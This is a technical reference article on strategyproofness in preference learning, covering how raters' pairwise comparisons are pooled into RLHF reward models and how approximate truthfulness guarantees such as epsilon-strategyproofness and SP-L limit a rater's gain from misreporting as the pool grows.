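# Approximate and large-population strategyproofness in preference learning

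## How do many raters' judgements become one reward model, and why would a rater misreport?

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements about its outputs instead of on rules written in advance. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers the way people like. Strategyproofness is an older idea from voting theory. A procedure for making a collective decision is strategyproof if no participant can ever benefit by misreporting what she wants.

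Preference learning is a collective decision, in which many people who disagree judge outputs and their judgements are combined to train a single system. A rater who cares how that system behaves, and knows that her answers shape it, can sometimes get a result she prefers by answering dishonestly. Fully preventing this requires large trade-offs, so researchers also study weaker guarantees, under which a rater gains little by lying, or gains less as more people take part.

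### From comparisons to rewards

A rater, called an annotator or labeler in many papers, is a person whose judgements train the system. She sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the one she prefers. This pairwise comparison is usually all she is asked for. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that developers settle for such limited information because people recognise acceptable behaviour when they see it but struggle to define it. If K raters each answer m comparisons, the training data contain K × m picks.

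Picks alone give no score to a response that no rater has seen. For that the developer fits a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better. The usual bridge from picks to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden strength p for each item, always positive, and makes the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j equal to i's share of their combined strength:

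$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Setting p equal to e^r turns strengths into rewards r, which may be any number, positive or negative:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable.

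The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the result. The fit infers the size of that difference from how consistently a rater answers. It is large if she picks the same response every time and small if she wavers, so she can exaggerate a preference by answering more consistently than her true preferences would lead her to.

Most of the theory adds one assumption, that rewards are linear in features. A response's features are a list of numbers φ that describe it, the same list for everybody. For a language model, as Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest, φ can be the representation of prompt and response that a pretrained model computes just before its final layer. What differs from person to person is the weight on each feature. Rater i's weights form her reward parameter θᵢ, and her reward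 for a response is the inner product of the two lists:

$$r_i = \langle \theta_i, \phi \rangle = \theta_{i,1}\phi_1 + \theta_{i,2}\phi_2 + \dots + \theta_{i,d}\phi_d$$

The linearity assumption is milder than it looks because, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, rewards need to be linear only in the chosen features, and a developer who finds the fit too crude can add more of them. The theory also assumes that no reward parameter vector is longer than B and no feature vector is longer than L. The magnitude of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so every reward lies between −BL and BL. These bounds limit what a rater stands to gain or lose. A learner that enforces B also limits how strong a preference she can report.

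### From many raters to one policy

The simplest way to pool the raters' judgements, and the one standard RLHF uses, is to fit a single reward model to all K × m comparisons, with no record of who answered what. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning rewards, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the probability that it wins a comparison, averaged over the raters and over the alternatives it might face.

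A response's Borda count depends on how often it wins, regardless of how strongly raters prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that four customers in five prefer other content by 0.1 units of reward, the fifth gains 2 units from reading about the grant, and everyone always picks what they prefer. Then 80% of the comparisons go against the grant information and the fitted model scores it lower, even though including it would raise customers' average reward by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32.

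A developer who wants to serve the average has to keep the raters apart, estimate a parameter for each of them, and combine the parameters afterwards. Zhong and colleagues work this way. What the developer finally chooses is a policy π, the rule by which the trained system picks its outputs. Let Jᵢ(π) be the reward that rater i truly gets from the policy, averaged over prompts. Average welfare is the mean of these over the raters:

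$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} J_i(\pi) = \langle \bar\theta, z(\pi) \rangle, \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

Here z(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs. The second equality follows from linearity, so the developer can maximise average welfare by averaging the K reward parameters and picking the policy that a rater with the averaged parameter would like best. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the same rule for a system that chooses randomly between two options with Bradley-Terry odds. This system approaches the optimum as the developer scales up the averaged parameter, because it then picks the higher-scoring option nearly every time.

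Real training adds a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues describe, the new policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. When β is large, even a small difference in reward shifts a lot of probability. Without the penalty, the policy always picks the response with the highest reward, and a rater's incentive to lie is easiest to see in this case.

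### How a lie pays

An average is easy to pull. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give about the plainest case there is. Three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If she says so, the average is 5. If she says 0, the average is 4, which is nearer to what she thinks right. (The median would be 6 either way.)

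Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same trick works on a trained policy. They demonstrate it on the method of Zhong and colleagues, whose analysis assumes that raters do not act strategically. The example has two raters, two outputs, and enough data for the learner to recover whatever parameters the raters report. Rater 1's true parameter is (1, 0), so she cares only about the first feature. Rater 2's is (0, 1), so she cares only about the second. One output is balanced, with features (1/2, 1/2), and the other is lopsided, with features (3/4, 0).

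| | Balanced output | Lopsided output |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average when both are honest | **1/2** | 3/8 |
| Rater 1's reward as she reports it, using (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average after her misreport | 1/4 | **3/8** |

With honest reports, the balanced output wins and rater 1 gets 1/2. If she instead reports (1, −1), the balanced output's average drops to 1/4 while the lopsided output's stays at 3/8, so the policy switches to the lopsided output. Rater 1 then gets 3/4, rater 2 gets nothing, and true average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

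Rater 1 tells the truth about the feature she cares about and falsely reports disliking one she is indifferent to. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she would pick the lopsided output over the other 56% of the time if she answered honestly, and she picks it 68% of the time when she answers as (1, −1). A sincere rater with those weights would produce the same record, so nothing in her answers shows that she is misreporting. She could also have changed the choice by exaggerating her true preference, with any report of the form (t, 0) where t is above 2, provided B allows it.

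A rater can also gain by misreporting when the method does not average. Kleine Buening and colleagues run nearly the same example against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. They change rater 2's parameter to (1/2, 1/2), which makes the balanced output worth 1/2 to her and the lopsided one 3/8. With honest reports, the method again selects the balanced output, because it leaves nobody below 1/2. When rater 1 reports (1, −1), the balanced output appears to give her zero, so the method selects the lopsided one and she gets 3/4, as before.

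Pooling raters' judgements anonymously does not protect the reward model from strategic misreporting. Under Borda count, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than she really would, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators in ordinary RLHF have an incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists as unsolved the problem of designing incentives, sampling and pooling together so that raters cannot steer a model.

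### What strategyproofness demands

The formal definition compares two things rater i might do while everybody else's answers stay fixed. Let Dᵢ be the answers she gives when she follows her true parameter θᵢ, let Dᵢ′ be the answers she gives when she follows some other parameter θᵢ′, and let D₋ᵢ be the answers of all the other raters. The learner turns the whole collection into a policy π. It is strategyproof if, for every rater, every true parameter, every false one and every possible D₋ᵢ,

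$$\mathbb{E}\, J_i\big(\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\, J_i\big(\pi(D_i', D_{-i})\big)$$

Both sides of the inequality use her true reward. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the randomness in her own picks. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a lie as answering every comparison as if she had different weights. They exclude flipping individual picks afterwards, because a rater might do that only to correct for noise. The definition is demanding because it must hold for "every possible D₋ᵢ", so honesty has to be her best option even if the others are lying, and even if she knows exactly what they have said.

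Wojtowicz and colleagues, adapting a classical result of Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, restate the condition in terms of menus. Once the other raters have answered, rater i's menu is the set of outcomes she can bring about by varying her own report. A learner is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets her the outcome she likes best on that menu. In the two-rater example, both outputs were on rater 1's menu and she preferred the lopsided one, but she got the other by reporting honestly.

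Almost no voting rule is strategyproof, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If voters may rank the options in any way, a rule without randomness that can produce three or more different winners either rewards some lie or is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her way. Conitzer and colleagues raise this problem for human feedback, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much welfare can be lost by requiring strategyproofness. In the worst case, a strategyproof learner with K raters achieves at most 1/K of the best attainable average welfare, however much data it has. This bound also applies to randomized learners, such as the one Wojtowicz and colleagues show to be strategyproof, which draws one rater by lot and trains the system to her taste. Real raters probably agree more than the raters in the worst-case proof. Still, strategyproof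 learners are hard to recommend to anyone who trains on a large pool, because the welfare they can guarantee is at most a tenth of the best attainable with ten raters and a thousandth with a thousand.

A single lie should also matter least in a large pool. Suppose the example had six raters, three of each kind, and one of the first kind reported (1, −1). The balanced output's average would fall from 1/2 to 5/12, still above the lopsided output's 3/8, so she would gain nothing. Reporting (1, −2) would change the choice, if B permits it. In a larger pool she would need a more extreme report, and eventually B would rule it out, unless the two outputs' averages were close to begin with or other raters were lying as well. Does the incentive to lie fade when each rater is one of thousands?

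## What does each approximate notion of truthfulness require?

A rater who knows exactly how the others have answered can gain by lying, however large the pool. In the example of the balanced and lopsided outputs, suppose that two thirds of the raters have the parameter (1, 0) and one third have (0, 1). Both outputs then average exactly 1/2. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the balanced output, a rater with (1, 0) can report (1, −0.1), a slight dislike of the second feature. This lowers the balanced output's average slightly, which is enough in a pool of any size to switch the policy to the lopsided output and raise her reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

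But she would seldom know that the pool is tied. Suppose she knows only that each of the others has the parameter (1, 0) with probability 2/3. The chance of an exact tie is then 15% in a pool of 30 and 0.5% in a pool of 30,000, so the same lie gains her 0.038 on average in the small pool and 0.0012 in the large one. Whether this learner counts as nearly truthful depends on whether we judge the lie by considering every set of reports the others might make, which economists call ex post, or by averaging over a probability distribution of those reports, which they call interim.

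### Four definitions

Dᵢ and Dᵢ′ are again rater i's answers when she follows her true parameter θ and a false one θ′, and D₋ᵢ are everyone else's. Her gain from the lie in a pool of K raters is

$$G_K(\theta, \theta'; D_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\, J_i\big(\pi(D_i', D_{-i})\big) - \mathbb{E}\, J_i\big(\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\big)$$

with her true reward in both terms. Under exact strategyproofness this gain is never positive. A learner is epsilon-strategyproof at pool size K if the gain never exceeds a fixed amount ε:

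$$G_K(\theta, \theta'; D_{-i}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i, \theta, \theta' \text{ and } D_{-i}$$

If the inequality holds at one pool size, it need not hold at any other with the same ε. Let ε(K) be the smallest ε for which it holds at pool size K, which is the largest gain that any lie can produce in any circumstances. A learner is asymptotically strategyproof if ε(K) goes to zero as K grows. The learner in the tied pool is not, because ε(K) is at least 1/4 whenever K is a multiple of three.

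Strategyproofness in the large, or SP-L, is an interim notion that the economists Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed for markets. Let μ be a probability distribution over reports that gives every possible report some chance, and let each of the other raters' reports be an independent draw from μ. A learner is SP-L if, for every such μ,

$$\max_{\theta, \theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{D_{-i} \sim \mu}\big[\,G_K(\theta, \theta'; D_{-i})\,\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } K \to \infty$$

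The distribution μ describes the others' reports, which may be untruthful. Azevedo and Budish assume a finite set of possible reports. This fits raters well enough, since a rater who answers m comparisons can submit only 2^m different sets of answers.

Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility also uses an average, but for one commonly known distribution μ₀ of true preferences instead of for every such μ. It assumes that the others report honestly and requires the expected gain from misreporting to be at most ε, or to go to zero as K grows.

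| Notion | Pool size | Reports by the others | Gain from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | Every K | Every possible set | Never positive |
| Epsilon-strategyproof | One given K | Every possible set | At most ε |
| Asymptotically strategyproof | K → ∞ | Every possible set | At most ε(K), which goes to 0 |
| SP-L | K → ∞ | Independent draws from any one distribution with full support | Goes to 0 on average |
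| Approximately Bayes-Nash | Given K, or K → ∞ | Honest draws from one known distribution | At most ε on average, or goes to 0 on average |

"Full support" in the table means that every report has positive probability.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define epsilon-strategyproofness for RLHF in the form given above. Their definition is ex post with respect to the other raters, since the bound must hold for any data they might supply. The bound only has to hold on average over the randomness in the rater's own picks, so a lie may gain her more than ε on a lucky draw. This averaging weakens the requirement little, because it covers only her own noise. The others' answers decide whether she faces a tie, and the bound must hold even for the answers that most favour her lie.

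### From strongest to weakest

Each notion that covers growing pools implies the next weaker one. An exactly strategyproof learner is asymptotically strategyproof because its ε(K) is zero for every K. An asymptotically strategyproof learner is SP-L because if no gain exceeds ε(K), the average gain doesn't either. An SP-L learner is approximately Bayes-Nash in a large pool because honest reports are draws from μ₀, which is one of the distributions that SP-L covers. This last step requires μ₀ to have full support and the raters' preferences to be independent draws.

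None of these implications holds in reverse. Azevedo and Budish use the uniform-price auction, a format in which governments sell bonds, to show that SP-L does not imply the asymptotic notion. Each bidder states how many units she wants and what she would pay for each, and all winners pay the highest price at which demand still covers the supply. In an invented example, the seller offers two units per bidder and every bidder wants three. Two thirds of the bidders value a unit at 10 and the rest at 1. Demand at a price of 10 exactly equals supply, so the price is 10 and the high bidders gain nothing by buying. If one of them claims a value of 2, demand falls short at every price above 2 and the price drops to 2. She then pays 6 for her three units instead of 30. She gains 24 by lying however many bidders there are, so the auction is not asymptotically strategyproof.

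A bidder who doesn't know the others' bids can expect to gain much less from lying. If each of the others has the high value with probability 2/3, her lie helps only when demand would otherwise have matched supply exactly. The odds of that are the same as for the tied raters, so her expected gain is about 3.7 with 30 bidders and 0.12 with 30,000. Azevedo and Budish show that this gain goes to zero as the market grows, for every distribution with full support. They need full support because, if all the others were certain to bid 10 for exactly two units each, demand would always equal supply, and a single bidder could bring the price down in a market of any size.

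### Taking prices as given

Azevedo and Budish explain SP-L through price-taking, the standard assumption that a buyer in a large market treats the price as fixed because her own purchase is too small to move it. When the others' reports are random and numerous, one more report barely changes the distribution of the total, just as one more coin toss among thousands barely changes the distribution of the number of heads. A participant can then treat that distribution, and any price that depends on it, as given. A mechanism is SP-L if honesty is optimal for a participant who takes both as given. The uniform-price auction is SP-L because a bidder who cannot move the price wants to buy exactly when her true value is above it.

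Under some mechanisms, even price-takers can gain by lying. The Boston mechanism, which many cities have used to assign pupils to schools, first gives each school's seats to the pupils who list it first, by lottery if there are too many. The *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives an example with two schools, each with seats for a sixth of the pupils. Two thirds of the pupils list school A first and one third list school B, so a pupil's chance of a seat is 1/4 if she lists A and 1/2 if she lists B. A pupil who values A at 1 and B at 0.6 expects 0.25 from listing A, her true favourite, and 0.30 from listing B. She gains by lying even though her choice doesn't change anybody's odds, and adding more pupils doesn't remove that gain.

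A city could try to remove this temptation by choosing strategically on the pupils' behalf. It asks them how much they value each school, forecasts the chance of admission as 1/4 at A and 1/2 at B, and enters each pupil for the school that is best for her at those odds. If two thirds of the pupils value B at less than half of A, the forecast is correct and honest reporting is optimal. The city then enters the pupil with values 1 and 0.6 in the lottery for B, which she would have chosen herself.

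Now suppose the reports come from a different distribution and the odds are reversed, to 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. The city still enters her for B, which is now worth 0.15 to her. If she had claimed to place no value on B, the city would have entered her for A, worth 0.5. The lie gains her 0.35 in a city of any size, so the scheme is not SP-L, although it is approximately Bayes-Nash under the distribution the city assumed.

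Azevedo and Budish repair such schemes by calculating the odds from the actual reports. If others misreport, the odds change accordingly, and an honest pupil still gets the entry that is best for her. They prove that this works for any mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes vary continuously with the distribution of preferences. In the limit, the repaired mechanism gives the same outcomes as the original. When this continuity condition holds, the designer of a large market therefore loses almost nothing by requiring SP-L instead of the Bayes-Nash notion.

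This kind of failure does not occur in large pools of raters, because raters all get the same policy, whereas pupils get different schools. No rater can therefore envy another's outcome, and Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism without envy is SP-L if it treats all participants alike.

At a fixed K, a rule can still be exactly truthful under one belief and not under another. Under plurality voting among options a, b and c, a voter who thinks all rankings equally likely should vote for her favourite, since by symmetry her vote helps any option equally. Leung, Lui and Pass (2014), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, credit Majumdar and Sen with proving that honesty is optimal under this uniform belief for a large class of voting rules. Leung, Lui and Pass also consider a voter who ranks c first and a second, and who believes each other voter will vote for a or b with equal probability. She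 gains by voting for a, and her expected gain shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K.

### Why average over the others' reports?

Azevedo and Budish defend the interim view by arguing that a participant in a large market may have some idea, possibly a wrong one, of how preferences are distributed, but doesn't know exactly what everyone else has reported. The Wharton School, which uses an SP-L mechanism to assign courses to its business students, advises them to be truthful because "you are only one of 1600 students". An ex post test would also rule out nearly every mechanism that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L, including several that have worked well in practice.

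They object to the Bayes-Nash notion for the opposite reason, because it assumes too much knowledge. Everyone must know the true distribution and know that the others know it. If honesty is nearly optimal under every distribution, participants need no forecast, and those who cannot make one are at no disadvantage.

SP-L also covers a rater who is unsure which distribution is right. Her expected gain goes to zero under each distribution she considers possible, so it goes to zero when she averages over them. Leung and colleagues use the same step for their notion of truthfulness. The developer could also treat groups of raters differently, for example by weighting doctors' answers more heavily than the general public's. In that case, Azevedo and Budish require only that no rater gain by posing as a different member of her own group.

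The interim view suits a rater who sees only her own comparisons. If she can also read the others' answers before giving her own, she can find out whether the pool is tied, so the right standard is an ex post guarantee.

### What epsilon measures

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure ε in units of the rater's own expected reward. Rewards lie between −BL and BL, so no lie can gain more than 2BL. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 therefore rules out nothing if BL is 1/4, but limits the gain to half a percent of the range if BL is 50. Azevedo and Budish scale every utility to lie between 0 and 1, so one has to divide a reward-based ε by 2BL before comparing it with theirs.

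The Bradley-Terry model relates these units to choice probabilities. A rater picks the better of two responses 52.5% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. So with ε = 0.1, she can gain at most an improvement she would barely notice in a single comparison by lying, while with ε = 3 she could gain one she would almost always notice.

Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, define approximate truthfulness without a reward scale. They study mechanisms that assign objects, such as school places, by lottery. For every object a, lying instead of reporting honestly may raise a person's chance of getting a or something she likes better by at most ε, whatever the others report. The mechanisms are asymptotically strategyproof if ε goes to zero as the market grows.

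A bound on these probabilities gives a bound on reward. List the outputs a policy might produce from worst to best for a given rater, with rewards r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ. Her expected reward is

$$r_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} (r_j - r_{j-1}) \cdot P(\text{output } j \text{ or better})$$

If lying raises each of these probabilities by at most ε, it raises the sum by at most ε(rₙ − r₁), which is no more than 2BLε. Comparing lotteries is the more cautious choice when the designer knows only how people rank the outcomes, because the guarantee then holds for any rewards that fit the ranking.

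A rater does best to be honest if the drawbacks of lying outweigh the gain of ε. She has to guess where the pool stands and work out which false answers would help, she may risk losing the job, and she may dislike lying. Her comparisons show how strongly she prefers one output to another, but not how much effort she would make to get it. A campaigner and a bored contractor could therefore have the same reward parameter but need very different gains before they would lie.

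A designer also cannot demand an arbitrarily small ε. Leung and colleagues report that Birrell and Pass found good voting rules with ε of the order of 1/K, and showed that Gibbard's impossibility result for randomized rules applies again once ε shrinks faster than 1/K². Ignoring constants, a good rule for 1,000 voters could have an ε of about a thousandth, but requiring an ε far below a millionth would be nearly as restrictive as requiring exact strategyproofness.

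### What a limit leaves open at K = 40

Asymptotic strategyproofness concerns only the limit as the number of raters K goes to infinity, so it places no restriction on any particular pool. For example, a developer could use an easily manipulated learner for pools of up to a million raters and a strategyproof one for larger pools, and the combination would be asymptotically strategyproof.

SP-L has another gap, because the pool size needed for protection may depend on the distribution μ. In the earlier auction, all the other bidders bid 10 for exactly two units. If each of them instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bidding something else, every bid can have positive probability, as SP-L requires. With 40 bidders, there is still a 96% chance that the other 39 all bid 10 for two units, which leaves the last bidder able to lower the price. Protection requires well over 1,000 bidders, and would require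 even more if the others were less likely to deviate from that bid.

Even the speed at which influence fades can be misleading. A voter is pivotal if her vote changes the outcome, which in a majority vote between A and B happens when the others are tied. Leung and colleagues recall an example by Chamberlain and Rothschild. A voter who is sure that each of the others will choose A with probability 0.51 has an exponentially small chance of being pivotal in a large electorate. If she thinks that the probability could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.53, her chance is of the order of 1/K. If she is sure that it is exactly 0.5, her chance is of the order of 1/√K. Calculated for particular numbers of voters, the chances are these:

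| Probability that each other voter chooses A | 40 others | 1,000 others | 100,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Anywhere from 0.49 to 0.53, all equally likely | 12.3% | 1.8% | 0.025% |
| Exactly 0.51 | 12.4% | 2.1% | About 5 in a trillion |

The three beliefs lead to very different predictions for 100,000 people and almost the same prediction for 40. Nobody has a reason to lie in a vote between two options, but when a lie can benefit the voter, its expected value depends on the same kind of chance.

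A rate of convergence gives a usable bound only if its constant is known. For mechanisms without envy, Azevedo and Budish bound the gain from misreporting by a constant times a quantity that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√K, and the constant depends on μ. At K = 40, 1/√K is 0.16, so the bound would be roughly a sixth of the utility range if the constant were 1. If the constant were 10, the bound would exceed the whole range and guarantee nothing. Azevedo and Budish concede that one can rarely determine from theory whether 1,000 participants is a large number. Their exception is the double auction, where buyers and sellers both submit bids. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed for one standard case that six buyers and six sellers are enough to get within 1% of full efficiency.

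Guarantees also differ in which number must grow for ε to shrink. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based learner whose ε shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons each rater answers. The bound does not depend on K, the number of raters, so recruiting more raters would not improve it.

### Three meanings of "nearly truthful"

All the definitions so far limit the gain from lying. People also call a mechanism nearly truthful when participants tell only small lies, or when the outcome is close to what honest reports would have produced. Rustichini and colleagues, for instance, measured how fast traders' misreports get smaller as a double auction grows. A learner can have any one of these three properties without the others.

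A small gain can come from a large lie. Suppose 1,000 people rate a response from 0 to 10 and the system uses the average. Someone who thinks the response deserves a 3, when the average is higher, can lower the average by only 0.003 if she reports 0. A smaller lie would lower it even less, so if she lies at all, she should report 0.

Small individual gains from misreporting don't keep the outcome close to the honest one either. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 people believe the response deserves a 6 and 450 believe it deserves a 3, so the honest average is 4.65. If they all exaggerate, the 550 report 10 and the 450 report 0, and the average rises to 5.5, even though no single person moves it by more than 0.004.

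Small lies can do large damage. In the tied pool, one rater changed a single entry of her report from 0 to −0.1, and the policy switched to an output worth nothing to a third of the pool. But when a rater whose honest rating is already below the median reports 0, even a large lie can be harmless, because the median doesn't change.

Which property matters depends on the use. A developer who wants to predict whether raters will lie needs to know how much they could gain by lying. A researcher who treats the answers as a record of what people value needs those answers to be close to the truth. The people who will live with the trained system need its policy to be close to the one that honest answers would have produced.

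A guarantee of small gains does not protect other people from a single rater's lie, because ε limits only what the liar gains. If she is almost indifferent between two outputs and everyone else cares a great deal about which is chosen, a lie that gains her 0.01 can reduce each other person's utility by a hundred times as much.

A guarantee that nobody gains much by misreporting is also different from a guarantee that most people gain nothing. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, point out that under SP-L, and even under asymptotic strategyproofness, there may be no finite market in which honesty is exactly optimal for any fixed share of the participants. They propose a stronger standard, uniform strategyproofness, which requires that the probability that honesty is exactly optimal for every participant, whatever the others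 report, approaches 1 as the market grows.

Their mechanism achieves this by rounding the overall distribution of reports to a point on a randomly placed grid before calculating prices, so a single report seldom changes the result. A coarser grid gives better protection, but the allocation fits people's actual preferences less well.

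## How far can one rater move the outcome as the pool grows?

A rater's lie can affect the policy only by changing the pooled reward. If reports are bounded, one rater's effect on the pooled reward shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of raters, whatever the others report. Her effect on the policy may not shrink at all, because it also depends on how the developer turns rewards into choices.

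Derivations below without a cited source are original to this reference. Except in the last part, on trained reward models, they assume that the learner averages one parameter per rater and has enough data to recover whatever parameters the raters report.

### One report's pull on the average

The pooled reward of an output is the average of the K rewards that the raters report for it. If rater i reports θ′ instead of θ and the others' reports stay fixed, the pooled reward of an output with features φ changes by

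$$\frac{1}{K}\langle \theta' - \theta, \phi\rangle, \qquad \text{which is at most } \frac{2BL}{K} \text{ in size.}$$

The limit holds because two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, and φ has length at most L. A rater reaches the limit only by reversing a preference of the greatest permitted strength. If B = L = 1, rewards run from −1 to 1, and one rater can move any output's pooled reward by at most 0.05 in a pool of 40 and 0.0005 in a pool of 4,000.

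Without the bound B, a rater who knows the others' reports can give the average parameter any value θ* by reporting Kθ* minus the sum of theirs. A larger pool only means she has to report a larger number. She can do nearly as well without knowing anything about the others. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows this for a related problem, in which N participants jointly estimate the average of their separate means, each contributing corrections that pull the estimate toward her own. If one of them multiplies her corrections by a factor a, the distance between the final estimate and her own mean shrinks to N/(a + N − 1) of what it would otherwise be. In a group of 1,000, a factor of 1,001 halves the distance and a factor of 9,001 cuts it to a tenth.

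Raters who only pick between responses can also produce unbounded reports. If a rater picks the same one of two responses 99 times out of 100, the Bradley-Terry fit puts the responses' rewards 4.6 apart. If she picks it all 100 times, the best-fitting difference is infinite. Honest raters can produce infinite differences too, since a rater whose true reward difference is 3 has a 62% chance of picking the better response ten times out of ten. A learner that fits each rater separately therefore has to impose a bound, even if every rater is honest.

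The learner can enforce the bound B by shortening any fitted parameter longer than B, or by rescaling every parameter to the same length. Rescaling discards information about which raters care more, and neither method stops a rater from misreporting the direction of her preferences. In the two-rater example of the balanced and lopsided outputs, rater 1 reported (1, −1). If the learner shortens this to length 1, giving (0.71, −0.71), the lopsided output still wins, by 0.265 to 0.25.

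### Picking the top-scoring output

Suppose the policy always picks the output with the highest pooled reward. One rater can lower that output's reward by at most 2BL/K and raise another's by at most the same amount. If the top output leads by more than 4BL/K, no single rater can change the outcome by lying. With B = L = 1, this threshold is 0.1 for 40 raters and 0.001 for 4,000.

With a smaller lead, a lie may switch the policy, and the liar gains according to how much she prefers the new output. In the pool tied between the balanced and lopsided outputs, a liar gained 1/4 however large the pool was, so this rule is not asymptotically strategyproof. Her gain can be far larger. Suppose two outputs have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and let B = L = 1. Rater 1's parameter is 0.9, rater 2's is −0.95, and everyone else's preferences cancel out. The parameters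 sum to −0.05, so the policy picks the second output and rater 1 gets −0.9. If she reports 1 instead of 0.9, the sum becomes 0.05, the policy picks the first output, and she gets 0.9, a gain of 1.8.

She gains 1.8 by exaggerating slightly, and no lie could gain more than 2. The number of raters whose preferences cancel out does not affect this gain. The gain approaches 2 as rater 1's parameter approaches 1 and rater 2's approaches −1. For a policy that picks the top-scoring output, the smallest ε that covers every case is therefore 2BL at every K, which gives no protection.

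Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of this. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can switch a policy that commits to one of them. Choosing at random among the tied outputs doesn't prevent this, because with two tied outputs, any change that breaks the tie moves one of them from probability 1/2 to 1. Xu considers near-ties common in language models, because many responses to a prompt can be about equally good.

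Some of these ties are harmless. When the policy switches from one output to another, a rater gains at most B times the distance between the two outputs' feature vectors, so she gains little from a switch between paraphrases. The dangerous ties are between very different outputs that are equally popular, and how often a pool comes close to such a tie depends on how the raters' preferences vary.

### Smoothing the policy with a penalty

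RLHF's usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight β. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{\bar r(y')/\beta}}$$

where π_ref is the original model, called the reference policy, and r̄ is the pooled reward. (This β is the inverse of the one in Halpern and colleagues' version of the formula, so a small β now means that training strongly favours high reward.)

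A lie changes each r̄(y) by at most 2BL/K, so it multiplies or divides the numerator by at most e^(2BL/(βK)). The same holds for the denominator. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(4BL/(βK)), in either direction, which means that it rises or falls by at most e^(4BL/(βK)) − 1 times its old value. Since the liar's true reward for an output is never larger than BL in size, adding up over the outputs gives

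$$\text{gain} \le BL\left(e^{4BL/(\beta K)} - 1\right)$$

For large K this is about 4(BL)²/(βK). It falls in proportion to 1/K whatever the other raters report, even when their reports produce ties, so a KL-regularised policy is asymptotically strategyproof. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound on the change in probabilities. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records, requires such a bound.

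The bound is weak in a small pool. With B = L = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 1.7 for 40 raters, which is nearly the whole range of 2, and 0.01 for 4,000 raters.

The bound can be tightened by measuring how much probability the policy moves between outputs. Xu proves that if no output's reward changes by more than Δ, then no set of outputs changes in probability by more than Δ/(2β). That result is for a penalty that favours randomness in general, but it carries over to the KL penalty because the reference policy adds the same term, β ln π_ref(y), to each output's reward before and after the lie. With Δ = 2BL/K, at most BL/(βK) of the probability moves. Moving it from the liar's worst output to her best gains her at most 2BL per unit of probability, so her total gain is at most 2(BL)²/(βK), or 0.5 for 40 raters.

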